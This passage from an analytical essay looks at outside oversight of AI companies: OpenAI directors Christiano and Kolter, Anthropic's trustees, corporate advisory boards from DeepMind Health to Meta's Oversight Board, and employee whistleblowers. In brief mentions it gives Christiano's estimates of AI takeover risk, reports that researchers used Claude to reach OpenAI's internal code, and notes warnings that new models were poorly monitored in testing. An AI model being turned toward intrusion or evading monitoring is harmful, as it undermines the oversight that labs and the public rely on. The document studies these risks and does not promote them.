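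He also has personal ties to OpenAI's competitors and assessors. He once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, began as part of the Alignment Research Center. These ties don't make him an ally of OpenAI's management, and some may make him less sympathetic to it. But the field is so small that people qualified to oversee one lab have usually worked with, lived with or founded organizations with the people who run or assess another.

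Reports disagree about whether he also held a government job. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes his post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's successor to the AI Safety Institute, in the past tense. Financial News writes that he had left CAISI but was still a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation says that he "is" a senior adviser at CAISI and will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Future recusal makes sense only if he was keeping the post, so the Foundation's version is the most likely. He had probably given up running the safety work but stayed on as an adviser.

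Axios also reports that he is joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

The recusal protects the government's evaluations from his loyalty to OpenAI. It also removes one of CAISI's most experienced people from all evaluations, including those of other labs. Financial News reports a further suspicion that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. An appointment can serve that purpose even if the appointee doesn't intend it to.

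### Speaking as a private citizen

Two months later Christiano was much blunter. On 10 November he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by telling the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He said that the past three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who followed the field closely. Six days later, Dwarkesh Patel published a long podcast interview with him.

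His figures from these occasions look inconsistent, partly because they answer different questions.

| Date (2026) | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September, written statement | Overall risk over the next year | 4% |
| 9 September, written statement | Overall risk over the next three years | 15% |
| 10 November, lecture | AI takeover if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About a coin flip |
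| 10 November, lecture | Misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or unable to live normally within a year | Maybe 20% |
| 16 November, interview | AI takeover over the next year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November, interview | The same, if developers go full speed without precautions | Significantly more than 10% |

The 20% includes collateral damage short of a takeover, so it should be higher than the 10%. The coin flip assumes that nobody slows down. The rise from 4% to 10% is less certain than it looks, because someone who believed 4% could also say "more like 10% than 1%", since 4 is proportionally closer to 10 (2.5 times) than to 1 (4 times). Still, he seems to have become more worried. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems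 had produced in about a month.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces Christiano as someone who recently joined OpenAI's board but is speaking "as a private citizen". Constantin writes that Christiano himself stressed this and said he was not reporting the board's views. Christiano thought there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if development didn't slow. He also demanded that labs, including the one he helps to oversee, stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better.

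He argued that algorithms are easy to steal. If a lab finds a much better way to train models and someone steals it, the lab can no longer safely slow down when its own models start to misbehave, because whoever has the stolen method will carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. He thought better security would take months at least, and possibly six to 12. He admitted that few people shared his view.

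Christiano gave no sign of using anything he had learned on the board. Patel brought up a public example of the security problem, in which researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. The forecast rests on trends that anyone in the field can debate. Christiano's expertise would earn him a hearing on these questions without a board seat, and the forecast deserves about as much weight as it would have in August.

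Journalists treated Christiano's board seat as relevant. The headlines of Gibbs's and Constantin's articles both identify him as an OpenAI board member, as does the headline of Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. Wilkins opens by presenting the coin flip as perhaps the best odds available, although Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless path. Altman's 2023 remark about the weight of a director's criticism thus describes what happened in 2026 quite well. Even when a disclaimer establishes that the board hasn't approved a statement, the audience still knows that a director is speaking.

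The disclaimer protects OpenAI from being held to Christiano's opinions, but it leaves listeners to guess whether private knowledge shaped them. By November he had spent two months on the SSC. He could not have disclosed anything he saw there that raised his estimate, nor could he easily have said that he had seen nothing worrying.

Wilkins also argues that Christiano's conduct undermines his warning, because someone who really believed it would not stay on the board of a company that was building the technology. But Christiano had said from the start that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and leaving would give up his chance to argue for that from inside. In Hirschman's terms, he chose voice over exit. It would count against him if he stayed for years while the company ignored him.

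His demand may also fall within his own committee's remit, since the SSC oversees safety and security practices in developing models as well as releasing them. Outsiders don't know whether he has proposed the pause there. In the interview he said he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he did not say where anyone stood. Gibbs's report of his lecture includes no response from OpenAI, which had just appointed him and called him an independent voice. A public rebuke would have been awkward, so the company's silence is weak evidence of whether it agreed.

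### Zico Kolter's silence

Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He has probably seen more of OpenAI's internal safety evidence than any other outside director. When he joined the board in August 2024, Carnegie Mellon published a statement in which he said he looked forward to helping "guide the amazing work being done at OpenAI". New directors often say such things, and the phrase stands out only because he has not said more since.

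In an interview published in November 2025, Kolter said that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had dealt with a problem (Fortune, 2025). He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. The public learned that it had made two such requests only when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by one of OpenAI's founders. That fact could have reassured people in 2025 without obvious harm to the company.

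Testimony is also better evidence than an interview, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution and opposing lawyers can ask about what the witness would prefer to leave out. Kolter's statement that he had met no pushback is still his own judgement, but the number of formal requests is a fact that others could check against documents.

Kolter said nothing in public after the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents of summer 2026. TechCrunch noted this in September, when it reported Christiano's appointment, and OpenAI did not answer its question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the incidents. He had decent reasons to stay silent. His committee was overseeing OpenAI's investigation, which the chair could prejudice by commenting before it finished, and he owes the nonprofit confidentiality. But he would have kept quiet for these reasons whether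 the committee was furious or satisfied, so his silence is not evidence that the company handled the incidents well.

Kolter's salary as a professor gives him some financial independence that an OpenAI employee lacks, but he has other business interests. OpenAI's announcement of his appointment listed him as chief expert at Bosch, the German engineering company, and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. The Bosch role has no obvious connection with OpenAI's safety decisions. Gray Swan matters more, because frontier labs are natural customers for a company that tests and protects AI models. An adviser to such a firm might want labs to take security seriously, which would make him stricter, but he might also hesitate to embarrass a possible client. Pham-Kanter found no significant bias among drug advisers with ties to competing companies, so a firm that served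 several labs would be less worrying than one that depended on OpenAI.

Kolter has had two years of access to the committee's evidence and has told the public almost nothing about it. Christiano has told the public a great deal, but nothing that he needed a board seat to know. Toner's paper was like Christiano's lecture in this respect, and she described what the board had been told only after she lost her seat. At OpenAI, then, serving directors have either given opinions based on public facts or stayed silent, and specific evidence has come out through departures and a court case.

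The consequences for directors also varied. Toner faced an attempt to remove her over a few paragraphs in an academic paper, while Christiano kept his seat after calling for a halt to work at the core of OpenAI's business. OpenAI may have become more tolerant. It may also have found Christiano easier to tolerate because he criticised the whole industry, whereas Toner had compared OpenAI unfavourably with a competitor. He had also published his main worries before joining the board, so the company already knew about them.

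### Anthropic's directors and trustees

No serving trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) appears to have criticised the company in public, nor does any of its outside directors. Trustees' public comments tend to appear in Anthropic's own announcements. For example, when the trust appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board in 2025, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, explained the choice in the company's press release. Amodei, who is both a director and the chief executive, often warns about the dangers of AI, but he speaks for the company and so isn't checking it from outside management.

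Christiano is the closest thing to an exception. He served on the trust until 2024, when he left to join the government. His September statement was about the whole industry, and in November he named both Anthropic and OpenAI as labs that intruders had got into. By then he had been off the trust for more than two years and sat on a competitor's board. Someone who distrusted his motives could say he was spreading the blame, though he was at least as hard on OpenAI.

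On paper, the trustees are independent enough to criticise Anthropic more easily than most insiders can. They may be silent because they think the company behaves well. They may instead get what they want by choosing directors and talking to management privately, and would complain publicly only if that failed. They may also not know enough to object. Most have demanding jobs elsewhere, and the trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what information the trustees are allowed to demand or reveal.

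OpenAI's board at least has a committee whose chair can be called to testify about it. At many other companies, outsiders can't tell whether the board considers AI risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and few of the companies documented any board oversight of AI risk.

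## Advisory councils and ethics boards of technology companies

Most of the outside advisers whom technology companies recruit to judge their conduct have no legal power over the companies, unlike directors and trustees. But some have been free to publish criticism based on what they saw inside, which directors mostly can't do. These advisers' record gives some idea of how far publicity can make up for a lack of power.

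| Body | Task | Members' pay | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers (2016–2018) | Review the company's work with British hospitals | None at first, then a small fee | An annual report |
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (2019) | Discuss the ethics of Google's AI | None | Google planned a summary of the discussions |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board (2018–2022) | Advise on police technology | Paid by Axon | Its own reports |
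| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Rule on disputed posts and advise on the rules | Paid by a trust that Meta funds | Its rulings, with reasons |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (since 2025) | Advise on users' mental health | Not public | Nothing that OpenAI has announced |
| Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (since 2026) | Advise AI companies on mathematical research | None | All its recommendations |

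### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

When DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, opened a health division in February 2016, it also announced a panel of outside reviewers. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) lists nine members, including its chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, and Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. The panel examined DeepMind's work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS), especially Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury.

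Few company advisers have had better terms than DeepMind Health's independent reviewers. They could ask any question and reach their own conclusions, according to *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company's reply to their first report. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, said in comments collected by the Science Media Centre that the panel had "unfettered access", its own budget and no non-disclosure agreements. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, even wrote the report's foreword before reading the report, according to *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017).

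Little money was involved. The reviewers were unpaid at first and had a budget of £50,000, and DeepMind later agreed to a fee of £6,157 a year, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) reports that the panel spent £59,315 in its first year.

The 2017 report came out two days after Britain's privacy regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital group, had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The reviewers wrote that, as far as they could tell, DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google. They warned that the public would suspect it of doing so anyway, and that this could delay useful work. medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, compared the report to a child asking his mother for an alibi.

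That is harsh on reviewers who had looked for data sharing and honestly reported that they found none. But the regulator, not the panel, established that the hospital had broken the law, even though the panel had had access for about a year. Full access is much less useful to people who don't know which documents to ask for. Quartz noted that none of the reviewers specialised in data protection, and that at a press briefing they seemed unsure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

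Accounts differ on why DeepMind set up the panel. Science|Business' *Google's DeepMind Health told explain how it will make money* says it was meant to defuse the controversy over patient records. DeepMind (2017) says it invited the reviewers long before any criticism from regulators or the media. The dates mostly support DeepMind, since it announced the panel in February 2016 and New Scientist revealed the scale of the data sharing at the end of April. But the Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June, so the panel may not have had any members when the controversy began.

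The second report, in June 2018, was tougher. Lovett's *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* reports that the panel questioned DeepMind's business model, its relationship with Google's parent company Alphabet, and its potential to become a monopoly. The reviewers told the company to explain how it made money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) quotes Huppert's foreword, which said that "‘good enough’ is not good enough" for a company so close to Google. Replying for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the panel's "robust challenges make us better".

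Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google. The company told reporters that a panel designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended. Huppert had already planned to step down because the panel had set a term limit for its chair. DeepMind said that the hospitals would keep control of their data, but the move created the close connection with Google that the reviewers had said the public feared. The reviewers could publish whatever they liked about DeepMind Health, but they had no say in whether it continued to exist.

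### Google's council of nine days

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April, before it met. The eight members were due to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning.

The dispute was over who sat on the council. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy, withdrew within days. Google then told the news site Vox that the council could not work as intended and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

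Kelsey Piper had argued in Vox that the unpaid members of ATEAC, Google's AI ethics council, could not understand everything the company was doing in four meetings. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve, regretted the council's closure in a blog post called *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. They may both be right, since a weak council could still have told Google something useful. Google's staff had good reason to care who advised the company, but their protest also shows that employees, as well as managers, can bring down an advisory board. The council had no charter or separate funding to protect it, so Google could end it with a short statement.

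### Axon's ethics board and its resignations

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, created an AI Ethics Board of academics, police officials and civil liberties advocates in 2018. In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and noted that it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Axon accepted the advice and said it would not sell face-matching products for its cameras.

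This is about as clear a success as any advisory board has had. Axon held back a feature that its customers might have bought, and said publicly that its ethics board was the reason. The sacrifice was small, though. The board objected mainly that the technology did not yet work well, so Axon could agree to wait without abandoning the idea.

In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to put such drones in schools, linked to constant camera surveillance. Board members had urged the company to hold back, and the board objected publicly on the day of the announcement. Within days, nine of its twelve members had resigned. Axon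 paused the project as the resignations became public.

The statement from those who resigned was more informative than most because it reported the board's earlier vote and described what Axon did afterwards. Resigning together also helped. A company can attribute one departure to a personal quarrel, but that is hard to do when three-quarters of a board leaves, and no member has to worry about being the only difficult one.

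It is less certain that the resignations stopped the drones. Journalists, teachers and gun-control advocates were also attacking the plan, and Smith described it as a long way from being a product. By resigning, the members also gave up their influence over everything else Axon did. The company replaced the board with a new advisory council, and in December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces on a watch list. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had been one of the nine, objected, but by then he was only an outside critic. A company can drop advice it accepted voluntarily whenever it wants, and Axon did so after about six years.

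### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board far stronger protection. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trust pays the members, who reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. Meta helped choose the first members, but only the trustees can remove a member, and they cannot do so because of how that member ruled. This makes the board less likely to lose its funding for displeasing Meta, though the company still decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

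Rulings by Meta's Oversight Board on whether a particular post stays up are binding unless following them would break the law. The board's recommendations about Meta's policies are only advice, but Meta must respond to them publicly within a fixed period. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

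Members of Meta's Oversight Board have criticised the company often and plainly. In 2021 they upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but objected that the company had made it indefinite, a penalty that was not in its own rules. They wrote that Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by sending them the case. They told it to choose a proper penalty within six months, and it chose a two-year suspension. In 2025, after Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its hate speech rules, they said that it had made the changes hastily and had published no evidence that it had first studied their effect on human rights.

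By the end of 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations and counted about three-quarters of them as carried out or under way. That count includes partial changes and measures that Meta says it has taken but hasn't published evidence for, so it is not the share of Meta's decisions that the board changed. Some recommendations also require much less than others. Explaining a rule more clearly costs almost nothing, while changing how the company treats its most valuable users may be expensive.

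One example of the second kind is cross-check, a programme that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before moderators removed them. While the board was considering Trump's case, the company told it that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, then leaked documents showing that the programme covered millions of users, and the board said publicly that the company had not been fully forthcoming. The board then reviewed cross-check and made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to 26 of them at least in part, but would not publicly label the accounts that got special treatment.

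The Oversight Board had money, staff, security and the right to publish, but it still had a misleading picture of Facebook until an employee leaked the truth. Adams and Ferreira identified the same problem in company directors, who depend on management for information. The board had to rely on another kind of insider, an employee with much less protection than its own members.

### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

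OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, when families were suing the company over suicides that they blamed on ChatGPT. The members study subjects such as child development, depression and the effects of social media. They meet the company regularly to discuss, for example, how ChatGPT should respond in sensitive situations, but OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the company remains responsible for its decisions. OpenAI initially named eight members, but its page listed six by June 2026.

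Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When the company briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a report in The Wall Street Journal. They thought users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors would gain access to the mode. One member warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

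The error rate of OpenAI's age-prediction software supported the members' second point. The software had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would let in as many as 12 million of them.

OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The advisers got the result they wanted, but it is doubtful how much they influenced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that investors' objections may have been decisive, since some saw little profit in a product that put the company's reputation at risk. Engineers were also struggling to train a model that would write erotica but not illegal material. AFP's report, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), mentions the resistance from staff and investors but not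 the advisers.

The timing also suggests that the council had little direct influence. Its members objected unanimously in January, but OpenAI kept working on adult mode for about two months and dropped it once the other problems had accumulated. The advice may still have mattered indirectly. When the objections leaked in March, opponents of adult mode could cite the company's own experts, and investors would not have wanted to see the phrase "sexy suicide coach" in headlines.

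The public learned of the objection only through the leak. For about two months, parents could read on OpenAI's website that leading experts were helping the company protect young people, but had no way to know that all of them opposed its most controversial plan for ChatGPT.

### The mathematicians who set their own terms

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes an independent group that would help the company decide how to share the results. Ten days earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had published a statement accusing AI companies of harming the subject.

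According to the advisory group AGMAI, OpenAI first approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they formed their own group instead, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join. AGMAI's nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group and provides legal and technical help. Melanie Matchett Wood, another member, told The Harvard Crimson that members are unpaid and will advise any AI company that wants advice (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026). *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) adds that members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the obvious duty of confidentiality.

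AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its advice after eight days. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest is practical advice for labs that continue to do so. OpenAI released more than 350 results a week later. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company drew on the group's recommendations, and readers can easily compare the two documents.

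| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued, calling such tests important for developing scientific tools |
| Publish in a scholarly archive that no AI lab controls | Used its own page on the code-hosting site GitHub, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Give a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
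| Give the time and cost of each result | Estimated the computing used, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Put proofs in a form that a computer can check, where possible | Did so for many proofs, with more to follow |
| Report how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, and let existing nonprofits choose which | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, without naming who would choose |

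OpenAI followed the advice most closely where it was least burdensome. The largest request was to stop the testing, which would have affected its research, and OpenAI didn't do so. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that a few of the released papers later needed correcting or withdrawing. Those errors might have been found before release if OpenAI had published more slowly. Still, OpenAI probably wouldn't have published figures on its failed attempts if nobody had asked for them. Readers need such figures because they can't judge a list of successes without knowing how many problems the model tried.

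This group judges how a company treats a branch of science, not whether a model is safe. But its procedure would suit safety claims well. Advisers publish specific requests, the company responds, and anyone can count what the company has not provided.

### A commission and an adviser at xAI

OpenAI also used outside advisers during the dispute over its legal structure. In April 2025, while trying to free its business from its nonprofit's control, it appointed a commission to advise on the nonprofit's future. The members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a doctor and former head of a large Californian health foundation, who later joined the well-being council. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) points out that the company needed the California Attorney General's approval for its plan, and that famous advisers could help its credibility.

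The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months. Its members then said publicly that the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that a nonprofit should stay in control, according to AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025). But the commission's report came out in July, and OpenAI had already announced in May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, that the nonprofit would keep control. Members may have argued for this in private, but the attorneys general could have blocked OpenAI's earlier plan, so they are a likelier reason for the change.

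Some advisers serve alone, such as Dan Hendrycks, who became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023. He runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about catastrophic risks from AI. He takes a symbolic salary of one dollar and holds no shares in xAI. In 2024 he also gave up his stake in Gray Swan, the AI security start-up that Zico Kolter advises, after critics said the company could profit from a California AI safety bill that his nonprofit was backing. Giving up the stake was a costly signal that he supported the bill for its own sake.

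In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing its model Grok 4 without publishing any safety test results. Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, TechCrunch reported. He was in a position to know and had almost no financial reason to mislead. But xAI had not published the results, so readers had to take his word that the tests existed and could not tell whether Grok 4 had passed them. A document that xAI published about the model in August was more useful to outsiders than his good reputation, because they could check it for faults.

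### The charge of lending respectability

Critics of advisory boards say that companies want the members' names more than their advice. The day after OpenAI's mathematics release, the Association for Human Mathematics said in a statement that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the central premise of its position (AHM, 2026). The association called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi objected more mildly in a comment on Hairer's post, writing that if AI companies had cared about academic standards, they could simply have hired some mathematicians to help them.

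Hairer had expected something like this. He wrote that it would be naive to think the labs wouldn't try to spin the group's advice, and that they were free to ignore it. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians who refuse to tell a company how to behave better are in a weak position to complain afterwards. Refusing would also have let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". He had signed the September statement calling on the companies to act, so he thought it would be hypocritical to back out at the first chance to talk to one.

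These are good reasons for talking to OpenAI, but they don't justify every form of advisory board. Hairer's colleagues evidently recognized this, since they turned down the form OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI's announcement presented its response to their advice favorably, mentioning that it drew on their recommendations but not that they had asked it to stop testing. But the announcement links to the recommendations, which make that request in their first paragraph, and the Association for Human Mathematics pointed this out a day later. When advice is public, a company that exaggerates how closely it followed the advice risks embarrassment.

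The charge applies better to the well-being council. Its members objected as firmly as advisers can, but until somebody leaked the objection, it did not reduce the respectability OpenAI gained from their names. Like Kolter's silence after the Hugging Face break-in, their presence on the council was no evidence either way. They may still have been right to join. A psychologist who makes ChatGPT somewhat safer for teenagers has done some good even if OpenAI also gains good publicity, and nobody else outside the company would have seen the plan in January. But members could have asked in advance for the right to publish a unanimous objection, or at least to say that one existed.

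Advisers are in the best position to ask for such terms before they join, because the company wants to announce their names and they have nothing to lose. After they join, their main threat is to resign. This threat can work, as it did for Axon's board, but a board can carry it out only once.

### When criticism changed a decision

Axon's 2019 decision about face recognition is the clearest case of a company changing course on its advisers' recommendation. The advisory board faced a narrow question about a product that Axon had not yet promised anyone. OpenAI's council had a much harder task with adult mode, because the chief executive had already announced it publicly. It probably also helped that Axon's board had published its reasons, since the company would have had to explain an early reversal.

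Requiring a company to reply to its reviewers also seems useful. Meta can reject a recommendation, but it has to say so, and each refusal gives journalists and regulators something specific to ask about. DeepMind replied to its reviewers voluntarily, and could thank them without explaining how it planned to make money.

Members' pay explains little about whether they criticise the company. The best-paid advisers, on Meta's Oversight Board, have criticised their company repeatedly, and so have the unpaid mathematicians. Both groups have income that the company can't easily cut off, which probably matters more than how much they are paid. This fits the survey by Barrios and colleagues, in which a company's right to review research damaged readers' trust more than a large fee did.

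Whatever the terms of their appointment, advisers had little influence when their advice threatened something the company valued highly. DeepMind Health moved into Google despite the reviewers' warning about public fears, OpenAI kept testing its models on mathematics, and Meta kept the names of its favoured users private. When a company did give up something substantial, it was also under pressure from others to do so. OpenAI had nervous investors, and Axon faced public outrage over the drones. Advisers may be most useful in such cases because they give the company's other critics expert arguments, but it is hard to tell how much the pressure would have achieved without them.

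These are only a few famous cases, and they probably overrepresent conflict, because advice that a company quietly follows rarely makes the news. For example, OpenAI says that some of its well-being advisers helped it decide which parental controls to build first and influenced the wording of the messages it sends to parents when a teenager may be in distress. That is believable, and those messages could matter a great deal to a family. But OpenAI chose which advice to mention, and when it refused its advisers' unanimous advice a few months later, it did not say so.

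## Employees who criticise their lab while working there

An employee who criticises a lab may depend on it for a salary, shares, friends and, for some foreign staff, permission to stay in the country, whereas an outside adviser usually has another job to return to if the company stops listening. But employees also see evidence that companies seldom show advisers, and in 2026 several spoke publicly about the conclusions they had drawn from it.

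### Interviews with ethics staff

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed a small group of people whose job was to handle ethics at technology companies. In *Owning Ethics* they call them "ethics owners", because in corporate language someone who "owns" a project is responsible for it even when other departments carry it out. The ethics owners had to work within their companies' existing habits of thought. Managers expected ethical problems to have technical solutions, trusted talented engineers to find them, and left little room for expensive changes, which makes it much easier to introduce a checklist than to cancel a product.

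In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at personal risk, drawing on interviews with about 25 people who worked on AI ethics in the industry. The companies had published principles, but their product teams often had no routine for applying them, so individuals had to raise objections themselves. Their workplaces were usually organised around launch dates and numerical targets, which ethical concerns rarely fitted. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Ali and colleagues conclude that people who raised ethical issues took on great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

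Interviews like these can show how speaking up becomes risky, but not how often companies punish it, since the people who agree to talk may have had unusually bad experiences. Safety researchers at frontier labs also have more bargaining power than most ethics staff, because competitors want to hire them, but they face similar pressure to launch. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI in October 2026 about two employees who had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

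### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to colleagues. In December Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Google said the paper ignored relevant research.

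Mitchell then searched her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked her account and dismissed her in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside Google.

The paper came out the following month, so anyone could judge whether it deserved to be withdrawn. Mitchell's case is harder to judge from outside. An unwelcome critic may also break a rule about documents, and an employer may enforce the rule only because of the criticism. To tell whether this happened, outsiders would need to know how Google treated employees who moved similar files but had no quarrel with management. The same difficulty came up at OpenAI five years later.

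### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's old exit agreements show how a lab can restrict criticism even from people who have left. They contained a non-disparagement clause, which Paul Christiano and others signed. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its help, so former staff had to worry about losing the chance to sell their shares as well as losing the shares themselves. William Saunders, a safety researcher who left in February 2024, had signed to keep his right to sell. He told TIME that he might lose access to shares worth millions of dollars for speaking to the magazine, even though OpenAI had by then said it would not enforce the agreement.

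OpenAI dropped the policy in May 2024, after Vox reported on it, and released most former employees from the clause. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. These reversals were valuable, but they came after a journalist and a few former employees had made the terms public.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that covered risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked for a promise not to retaliate against employees who went public after the other channels had failed.

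The signatories gave few examples of the dangers they had seen, as Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They had an excuse, since they were still bound by confidentiality agreements, which cover far more than disparaging remarks about the company. But readers couldn't tell whether the signatories were withholding alarming facts or had none. The letter was most persuasive about the contracts, which outsiders could read for themselves.

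Contracts weren't the only restraint. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was suitable to publish. If he was right, OpenAI's published research gave a rosier picture than the research its staff wanted to publish.

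### The warnings of summer 2026

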